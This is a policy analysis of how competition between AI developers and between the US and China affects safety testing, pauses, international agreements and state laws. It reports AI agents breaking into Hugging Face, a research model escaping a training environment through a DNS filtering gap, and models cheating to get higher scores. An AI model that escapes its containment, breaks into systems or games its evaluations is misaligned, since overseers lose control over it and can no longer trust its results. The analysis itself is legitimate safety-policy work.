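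### Shorter tests and late reports

Reports about testing are more direct evidence, because they concern work that people did or didn't do. OpenAI spent about six months testing and refining GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of its next big model, GPT-4o, into a single week to meet a May launch date. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

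In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for evaluations that had once taken months, and that some testers of its o3 model had less than a week. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. One person who had tested GPT-4 recalled that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

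Other developers published their safety documents late:

| Model | First public release | Safety document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

Google called the March release of Gemini experimental. A late document doesn't prove that the tests were late too. Writing one costs little compared with training a model, so the delay may be due more to the document's low priority than to competition.

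The reports about OpenAI are better evidence because they come from people who saw the work, and they include a motive. But those people spoke anonymously, and the number of days spent testing is a crude measure of effort. A team that runs 10,000 automated tests in a week may learn more than one that runs 500 by hand in three months, although it is more likely to miss faults that take two months to notice.

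In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required, and OpenAI denied it. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher blames the arrangement more than the people, because each company writes its own rules, judges whether it has kept them and falls behind its rivals if it slows down. Only the last of these problems comes from competition, since a company with no rivals would still be tempted to judge itself leniently.

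### OpenAI's two pauses

The best evidence that competition has not made developers cut safety work also comes from OpenAI. On 7 August 2026, less than a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company decided that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes its response to both problems. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold after that. It also expanded its monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

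According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety, and its framework had committed it to pause at the Critical level. The voluntary promise apparently held, and OpenAI did not wait for its rivals. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's decision with Meta's acceleration. OpenAI's move came in August, the month after the Future of Life Institute complained that developers who endorsed a slowdown all made it conditional on others, and that none would commit to move first.

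OpenAI paused again after a research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September. The model used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to get out and contact an outside chatbot, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, as The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it met the safety standards, and that OpenAI's new requirements slow down releases.

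These decisions suggest that competition does not always override safety, though it may do so until something goes badly wrong. Both pauses came after OpenAI's models had escaped the environments meant to contain them, which gave the company selfish reasons to stop and repair its defences. The pauses were also short. Two weeks is about an eighth of the four-month lead over open-weight models that Mozilla estimated, though OpenAI's closest rivals are much nearer than that.

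OpenAI kept its promise in August, but the promise may not last. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, but by August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios. If the new version sets weaker requirements for models at the Critical level, now that OpenAI has seen what it loses by pausing, that would support the pessimists' view that competition leads developers to cut safety work.

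Anthropic also accepted commercial losses when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview and blocked most biology in Fable 5. But governments can impose restraint too. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5 within days of its release in June, citing national security.

### Can competition make models safer?

Anthropic hoped from the start that its policy would begin a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards, and to some extent it did. OpenAI published a similar framework three months after Anthropic's first one, and Google DeepMind did so after eight. Anthropic also says that some companies copied its filters against biological weapons, and that governments drew on the frameworks when they wrote laws such as California's. But companies can also copy one another when they weaken their commitments. Google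 DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic published their clauses about rivals within about a year of one another, although Karnofsky points out that METR had suggested something similar in 2023.

Safety can also be a selling point if customers are able to compare products. In early December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker of its own safety tests. One group of tests measures how often a model cheats to get a good score, and another measures how often an attacker can take control of it by hiding instructions in a document or web page, which is known as prompt injection. The results come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*:

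| Test | Among the best | Among the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating, across 25 scenarios | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8%; Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 4.1% | xAI's Grok 4.7, 50.9%; Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |
| Prompt injection, within 15 attacks | Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon, 2.5% | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64.7%; Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% |

All these developers sell into much the same market, yet the highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so competition doesn't push everyone down to the same level. The Future of Life Institute's grades, which cover company practices as well as models, also ranged from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Differences in management, skills and priorities must matter a great deal.

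But the tracker doesn't show that competition is harmless, because it has no figures for how the same companies would have done without rivals. Perhaps all of them would have done better. The spread between companies roughly matches what some race models predict, since a developer that is behind has more reason to cut safety work. But such a developer may also do worse because it has less money for safety or is selling a smaller, cheaper model.

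The results also depend on what the tests measure. Competition for customers should reduce cheating and prompt injection, which hurt paying customers, but it does much less to strengthen safeguards against misuse. The tracker found that protections against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist and co-founder, hopes the tracker will get developers to compete on safety. The company says it pays for its public evaluations itself. It developed 12 of the tests with Nvidia and still ranked an Nvidia model last on prompt injection, which suggests the partnership didn't bias the results. But Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so it would be good for someone else to confirm which models cheat least.

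### Ruling out other explanations

Developers sometimes loosen a rule because they had misjudged the risk. Anthropic's first policy required stricter safeguards if a model showed early signs of autonomy, but in October 2024 the company decided that those signs didn't call for them. It also allowed six months instead of three between some assessments, because frequent testing had left its staff too little time to design better tests. Both changes made the policy less strict, but they may have been right.

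On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that would apply to the model so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the model's biological risks came mostly from large numbers of ordinary users. The argument is reasonable, but given the timing, it is also reasonable to suspect that the launch date influenced it. A changelog may not show whether a change like this was an honest correction or a concession to commercial pressure.

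Commercial pressure also comes from sources other than competition. A company with no rivals would still have investors who wanted revenue sooner, and might still shorten its safety tests. Competition is the cause only if the company would have done more safety work without rivals, and nobody can observe the same company both with and without them.

Better records could still separate the explanations, because they predict different things:

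| Explanation for less testing or looser rules | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Rivalry | Tests get shorter after a rival's launch and longer when rivals slow down; the cuts fall mainly on safeguards that customers don't notice |
| A corrected view of the risk | Changes follow new evidence, go in both directions and don't cluster before launches |
| Better testing tools | Tests take less time but find at least as many faults, whatever rivals are doing |
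| General impatience for revenue | Tests are just as short for products without close rivals |

Suppose a hypothetical developer spends 30 days testing its misuse safeguards and 30 days testing everyday reliability. After a rival's surprise launch, it spends 15 days on misuse and 27 on reliability. If better tools saved the same amount of time on both, they account for about 3 of the 15 days cut from misuse testing, and the other 12 were probably cut because of the rival. Comparing 50 launches at several companies this way might provide strong evidence, though a single case would provide little.

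OpenAI's pauses allow a similar test, because their dates are known and had nothing to do with its rivals' safety work. If competition affects how long developers spend on testing, those rivals should have felt slightly less hurried during the pauses, unless they saw a chance to overtake OpenAI. It would be cheaper to repeat the race experiment with some participants playing alone for the same payments.

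The companies already have most of the data, including the hours and computation they spent on each safety test, the faults they found, and when managers set each launch date. The state laws require large developers to publish their reasons for materially changing their frameworks, but not to say how long they tested a model.

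## Does rivalry between the United States and China leave room for safety rules?

The US government could order two competing American companies to slow down, but no authority can order both the United States and China to do so. Any safety rule that binds both countries therefore depends on each choosing to follow it. American officials also cite the rivalry as a reason not to bind their own companies.

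### The case for staying ahead

Supporters of speed argue that a country with a lead in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, could greatly expand its economy and invent weapons that its rivals can't counter. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a well-known version of the argument in June 2024. He feared that a country only months behind might never catch up. He thought a treaty would be very unstable, because either side could easily break out of it and would gain so much by doing so. He also thought a lead was good for safety, because the leader could use part of it for extra alignment work at the most dangerous moment and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

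*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also quotes Hunter Ash, who argues that AI lacks the deterrent that has kept nuclear powers from attacking each other. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and the threat of retaliation keeps its enemies from using theirs. But if a country secretly builds a working superintelligence, the others have lost before they can respond. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of disaster well above 50%.

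Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, says that attackers are already using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The political scientist Sarah Kreps goes further, arguing that faster development could make relations between the great powers more stable (Perry World House, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025).

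President Trump told reporters on 20 November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's current name for AI, "super intelligence", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. In September he had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump thus treats the lead as a reason not to slow down, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly so that the leader would be able to. Trump has since said that he is open to "reasonable" regulation, as long as it doesn't destroy trillions of dollars of value.

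### What could go wrong for the leader

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) name three dangers of an AI race between the United States and China. The United States could lose, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of the technology, whichever country built it.

They also question whether coming first would give either country a decisive advantage. Some analysts expect superintelligence to find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, which would leave that enemy unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat even a search run by a superintelligence. If Fearon is right, the loser of the race could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the winner couldn't simply dictate terms.

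A state that is losing might also act before the race is over. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that any state's bid for AI dominance would provoke its rivals to sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and propose it as a form of deterrence. Rendall and his co-authors are not sure that cyberattacks would be enough, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous. They think governments may at first dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive attack less likely. A government that could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might risk an attack.

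Theft of AI models also weakens the case for developing AI faster. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing model weights (the trained parameters) from American companies. If it is, China soon gets every American advance, and a faster race brings both countries to dangerous models sooner without widening the American lead. People who want the United States to win therefore have as much reason as people who fear AI to support rules that make developers protect their models.

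Losing control of AI would hurt both countries. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at about even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano used to be head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, but the figure is his judgement, and many experts would give a much lower one. A supporter of racing can accept the figure and still want to race, arguing that a careless rival would create the same danger anyway. Whether that argument works depends on what each country stands to gain or lose by racing or holding back.

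### RAND's two games

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will build AGI first. The winner receives a payoff of *A* and the other receives *B*. The difference between these payoffs plays roughly the same role as enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Countries that choose the same pace have an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, each country's payoff falls by *c* to reflect the added risk of misuse, war or loss of control.

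If the rival is holding back, a country that accelerates raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, so it gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. It races if the gain exceeds *c*. If the rival is already racing, the country loses *c* whether or not it races, so it always does better to race too.

With the invented values *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16. These are one country's payoffs at two levels of danger:

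| Outcome | Low danger (*c* = 10) | High danger (*c* = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates and its rival holds back | 66 | 46 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| It holds back and its rival accelerates | 34 | 14 |

When the danger is low, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries end up with 50 instead of 60. When it is high, this is a coordination game, so an agreement can last if each country trusts the other. A country should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 16/30 chance (about 53%) that its rival will do the same. If *c* rose to 80, a 20% chance would be enough.

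Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments agree about the danger. If they disagree, the less worried government decides the outcome. Suppose Washington puts *c* at 10 and Beijing puts it at 30. Washington races, and Beijing races too because it expects Washington to.

The model is also pessimistic about what one country can achieve alone, because it assumes the full harm occurs as soon as anyone accelerates, even if the careful country wins. If only a rushed AGI is dangerous, a careful winner avoids the harm for everyone, so holding back does some good even against a rival that races. In the example, a country would then hold back whatever its rival did once *c* passed about 53. Cheating on an agreement also becomes slightly safer, since the cheater might lose the race, so an agreement is stable only when *c* is above about 23 instead of 16.

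In another version, AGI may arrive in any round and the countries can respond to each other. An agreement can then survive even when the danger is low, because each country can punish cheating by racing permanently, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. Suppose both paces earn the same amount of money until AGI arrives. A cheater eventually suffers the loss of 10, because cheating starts a permanent race, but it gets the gain of 16 only if AGI arrives before its rival finds out. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of that is above 10/16, or 62.5%. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any month, the chance is 46% when inspectors need a year to notice cheating, which is fast enough, and 71% when they need two years, which is too slow. The agreement is harder to keep if accelerating also brings higher profits before AGI arrives.

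Philip Root is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also published by RAND. His model lets the two countries sabotage each other. In the one-off game, they would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating, but sabotage is the dominant policy for both. He then adds AGI "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition worse. Abraham and colleagues found that repeated play can help, so the two studies differ on whether a long race is safer than a short one. More importantly, in both studies cooperation becomes much easier once a growing danger threatens both countries. Root thinks this cooperation could take the form of an agreement against the spread of AGI.

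### The danger at which the game changes

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* answers Ash directly. In its argument, *W* is the value of winning, *D* is the harm of a disaster, and *q* is the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If neither country builds superintelligence, each gets 0. A country that builds it while its rival holds back can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. That is less than 0 once *q* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*), and the race then becomes a stag hunt, a kind of coordination game. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the cutoff is 10%. Ash's figure of more than 50% would be right only for someone who thought *W* was larger than *D*.

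The cutoff doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, because it compares building alone with nobody building at all. This is a good reply to the claim that fear of Chinese domination makes an agreement impossible. But the fear still matters, because it raises how much each side must trust the other to hold back. Suppose that *q* is 20% and a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is exactly as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back if it sees at least a 44% chance that its rival will. If losing is three times as bad as that, the chance must be at least about 62%.

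The disagreement therefore depends on what the people in charge believe about the danger. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement with China may well be possible in principle. Heads of government have given no such figures. A leader who puts the chance at 1%, and thinks a disaster would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race.

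### How long is the American lead?

Trump said in September that the United States was ahead of China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two years. He gave no source. Mozilla estimated the gap to the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, at just over four months. For models that people can use, a gap of several months is better supported. Neither estimate is much help in judging models that companies have built but not released.

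The gap in chips is probably wider. The most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200, which Bessent calls second-tier, and he thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". A country with fewer good chips can run fewer copies of a model, even if the model is as good. In the week of the November summit, the US Commerce Department also moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centres abroad.

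If Trump's estimate is right, it weakens his case against safety rules. A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced in November, would use up about a ninth of a one-year lead but about a third of a four-month lead. In RAND's terms, if the United States had a 95% chance of winning even at a careful pace, accelerating could add at most five points, which is worth only 4 in the invented example. That is less than even the low cost of 10, so the United States should hold back as long as China does. Supporters of speed can reply that leaders who slow down lose their lead, which is reasonable if the delay is long or repeated.

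Aschenbrenner's plan to use the American lead over China for safety work also has a practical difficulty. Several American companies share that lead, and the one in front is usually only slightly ahead of the next. If it slows down alone, an American rival will overtake it long before a Chinese one catches up. Only the government could make them all slow down together.

### What China says and does

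China already regulates AI services, in some ways more strictly than the United States does. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must follow rules on content and training data. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, a chatbot needs official clearance before launch, which no American law requires. But the tests mostly cover illegal or politically sensitive content. The measures also exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they would not have covered the 2026 accidents in American and British laboratories.

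Chinese developers have also made safety promises. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed voluntary commitments to test their models and manage their risks. In 2025 the state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Detailed policies from individual companies are much rarer. METR compared the safety policies of 12 companies in December 2025, and none of those companies was Chinese.

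On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Such standards could cover training and internal testing, which the 2023 measures don't, but the agency's statement is a plan, not a law. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers warned about in September.

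Two weeks later, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a stronger warning by 青原 (2026), or Qing Yuan. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of governing AI globally") points to signs that frontier models are escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan writes that AI could develop goals people did not intend during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, and might even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also argues that no country can handle such risks alone.

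According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. That matters for the game models because an agreement needs both governments to believe in the danger. But the essay doesn't call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Chinese companies don't sound as though they are slowing down. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese developers are starting to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence, which might lead them to see less danger in the race.

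Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and no clear public sign that Beijing is trying to get there before Washington. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a race comes almost entirely from Americans, many of them in the technology industry. China could still start racing if American leaders convinced it that a race was on. Krasodomski (2026) worries in *Is AI really getting out of control?* that Anthropic's warnings could become a pretext for escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

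The two sides disagree most sharply about export controls on chips. 青原 blames "individual countries" for repeated rounds of controls and says these have eroded the trust that great powers need to control military AI or assess risks together. Wiblin thinks stronger controls would improve America's negotiating position if it ever wanted a treaty. Both could be right, because controls may make China more willing to negotiate but also less likely to trust what America offers.

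### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. At their Washington summit in September, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House set no date for the channel to open. It also left unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

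Even an informal channel could prevent a disaster. If AI agents in a Chinese laboratory escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into an American power company, officials in Washington might take it for an attack. A quick message from Beijing could explain the accident and help both sides stop the agents, although the Americans would still have to decide whether to believe the message. Neither country would have to slow its AI development to set up such a channel, which is probably why the two could agree on one.

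Bessent wants the dialogue to go further, and he expects the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rendall and colleagues favour such sharing because no country gains when its rival loses control of an AI. They note that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Good tests for dangerous abilities may be harder to share, since a rival can also learn from them what to aim for. Trump said in September that he was "not looking to open it up".

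When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to Bessent, who announced the agreement the next day. The Chinese news agency Xinhua described it more generally, reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The new understanding covers more than the 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how it would work. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because an inspector could hardly tell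 from outside whether an officer had considered a target or approved it without thinking.

Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but neither side has published either. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese record of the meeting includes a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but in the same week China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip restrictions. The leaders plan to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

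### Declarations by everyone else

Other governments and the United Nations made three proposals in November 2026:

| Initiative | Who supports it | What it asks for | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 9 November | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | Outside testing "where appropriate"; shared alerts about serious incidents | Nothing: no deadlines and no common limits on risk |
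| UN Secretary-General's call, 23 November | António Guterres | A global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight | Nothing yet: it is a request to governments |
| Manchester Compact, 30 November | The British government | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, beneficial uses | Nothing yet: no country has signed |

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. This is a step back from 2023, when both countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park, though that declaration required nothing of them. The Paris Call is more specific and covers several leading American developers directly, so it may improve how those companies share warnings, but it gives companies no assurance about rivals that haven't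 signed.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has a better chance of bringing the United States and China together for talks, because both belong to the G20 and Britain will hold its presidency in 2027. In a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The UN chief, Guterres, represents a wider membership and has set an earlier deadline, which Al Jazeera reports in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. 青原 also wants the UN at the centre and criticises small groups of countries that bypass it. The UN includes everyone whose agreement matters, but 青原 concedes that negotiating a single global standard often takes years.

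### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments that compete with each other may also press their own companies to drop limits on how people use AI. Anthropic asked the US government to promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep a company's products out of defence work, and Anthropic sued.

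In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

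The government has a serious argument. A commander needs to know that a tool will work during an operation, and voters can remove a president who misuses AI but not a chief executive who withholds it. The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

That reasoning is a problem for safety standards, which depend on the same ability. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw has to be able to tighten the model's safeguards or withdraw the model. If the government treats this control as a threat when it buys AI, developers have a commercial reason to give it up, at least for military customers.

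The dispute also shows that the government treats promises to a rival differently from promises to a supplier. In November it told China that humans would be involved in major military decisions, which is close to part of what Anthropic had asked for. But the administration can interpret its understanding with Xi as it likes, whereas Anthropic might have enforced a contract. A developer that insists on such limits must be willing to lose the Pentagon's business to a competitor that doesn't ask for them.

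## Has the fear of falling behind weakened the laws?

Legislators can fear falling behind as much as developers do. A company can tell a governor that a strict law will drive away jobs and investment, and the governor knows that other states would welcome both. National governments make the same argument about foreign rivals. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's 2025 warning to the US government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google told the same officials that AI was a "global competition" and that policy would decide who won.

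Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". A government drops safety rules to get ahead and expects to write new ones later from a position of strength. This makes sense only if the lead lasts, the extra speed makes the country safer, and the rules would have slowed developers down. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false. But people can repeat an argument for years without changing any law, so the best evidence of whether this one has weakened the laws is what lawmakers took out of their bills and when they did it.

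### California's first bill

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, was much stricter than the law the state has now. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The bill required developers to write a safety plan before training such a model and to make sure they could shut it down. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also required them to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that rented out large amounts of computing power had to check who their customers were.

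The bill set off an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry, according to Brice (2024) in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. OpenAI wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that the bill could push engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Google and Meta also opposed it. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic concluded after some amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

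Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to regulating models by their size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic uses without considering whether AI was being used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems and their abilities were developing. He raised competition too, noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warning against curtailing innovation. But he agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that California might have to act alone.

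A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so his objection to size thresholds can't fully explain the veto. The bills differ more in what developers have to do. SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, ban on dangerous releases, audits and 
customer checks by computing companies. Developers have 15 days to report most incidents instead of three. The maximum fine is $1 million, whereas SB 1047 allowed fines for a first serious violation of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million for a $100 million model. SB 53 keeps the safety plan, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

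Newsom can reply that he had asked for evidence and got it. After the veto he appointed a group of experts, whose report in June 2025 recommended disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which are in SB 53. But the experts also saw value in outside assessment, and lawmakers removed an audit requirement from SB 53 shortly before passing it.

Some of the weakening happened before the veto, at the request of people who wanted regulation. In July 2024 Anthropic asked lawmakers not to let the state punish a developer for poor precautions before any harm occurred, because nobody yet knew which precautions were best. The legislature largely agreed. It also dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division and gave oversight to a board, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

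### What New York took out

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like the bill Newsom had vetoed, it would have banned dangerous releases. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the whole text with a near copy of SB 53. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes a stalemate, then a compromise based on California's law. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

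| | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban; the developer publishes a summary of the risks |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Size of harm | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
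| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

The amendment made some parts of the law stricter. It halved the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe and removed a demanding causation test, which counted harm done by a human attacker only if the developer could reasonably have foreseen and prevented it. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* lists other additions, including a public report with each new model and a state office that can write further rules. The bill's sponsors restored the 72-hour deadline, which Hochul had wanted to lengthen to 15 days.

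The least noticed loss may be the old definition of a safety incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required developers to report a model that acted on its own without a user's request, the theft of a model, or a critical failure of the controls on it. They would have had to report such an incident even if nobody was hurt, as long as it gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face break-in appears to fit that description. If Hochul had signed the bill without an agreement to change it, it would have taken effect in March 2026, four months before the break-in. OpenAI might still have argued that it ran the tests outside New York, since the act covered only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

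Fear of China is a hard way to explain the change from a test based on computing costs to one based on revenue. City & State points out that the old test would have covered Chinese developers with low revenue and well-funded start-ups with almost no revenue. The new test gives both groups lighter duties than it gives their largest American competitors.

Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Copying California also meant that New York would not be much stricter than its main competitor for AI companies. That spares developers from following two very different laws. But it also gives the first state to legislate a great deal of influence over the others, because a company that gets a provision removed in California may not have to fight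 it again in New York.

### What Europe postponed

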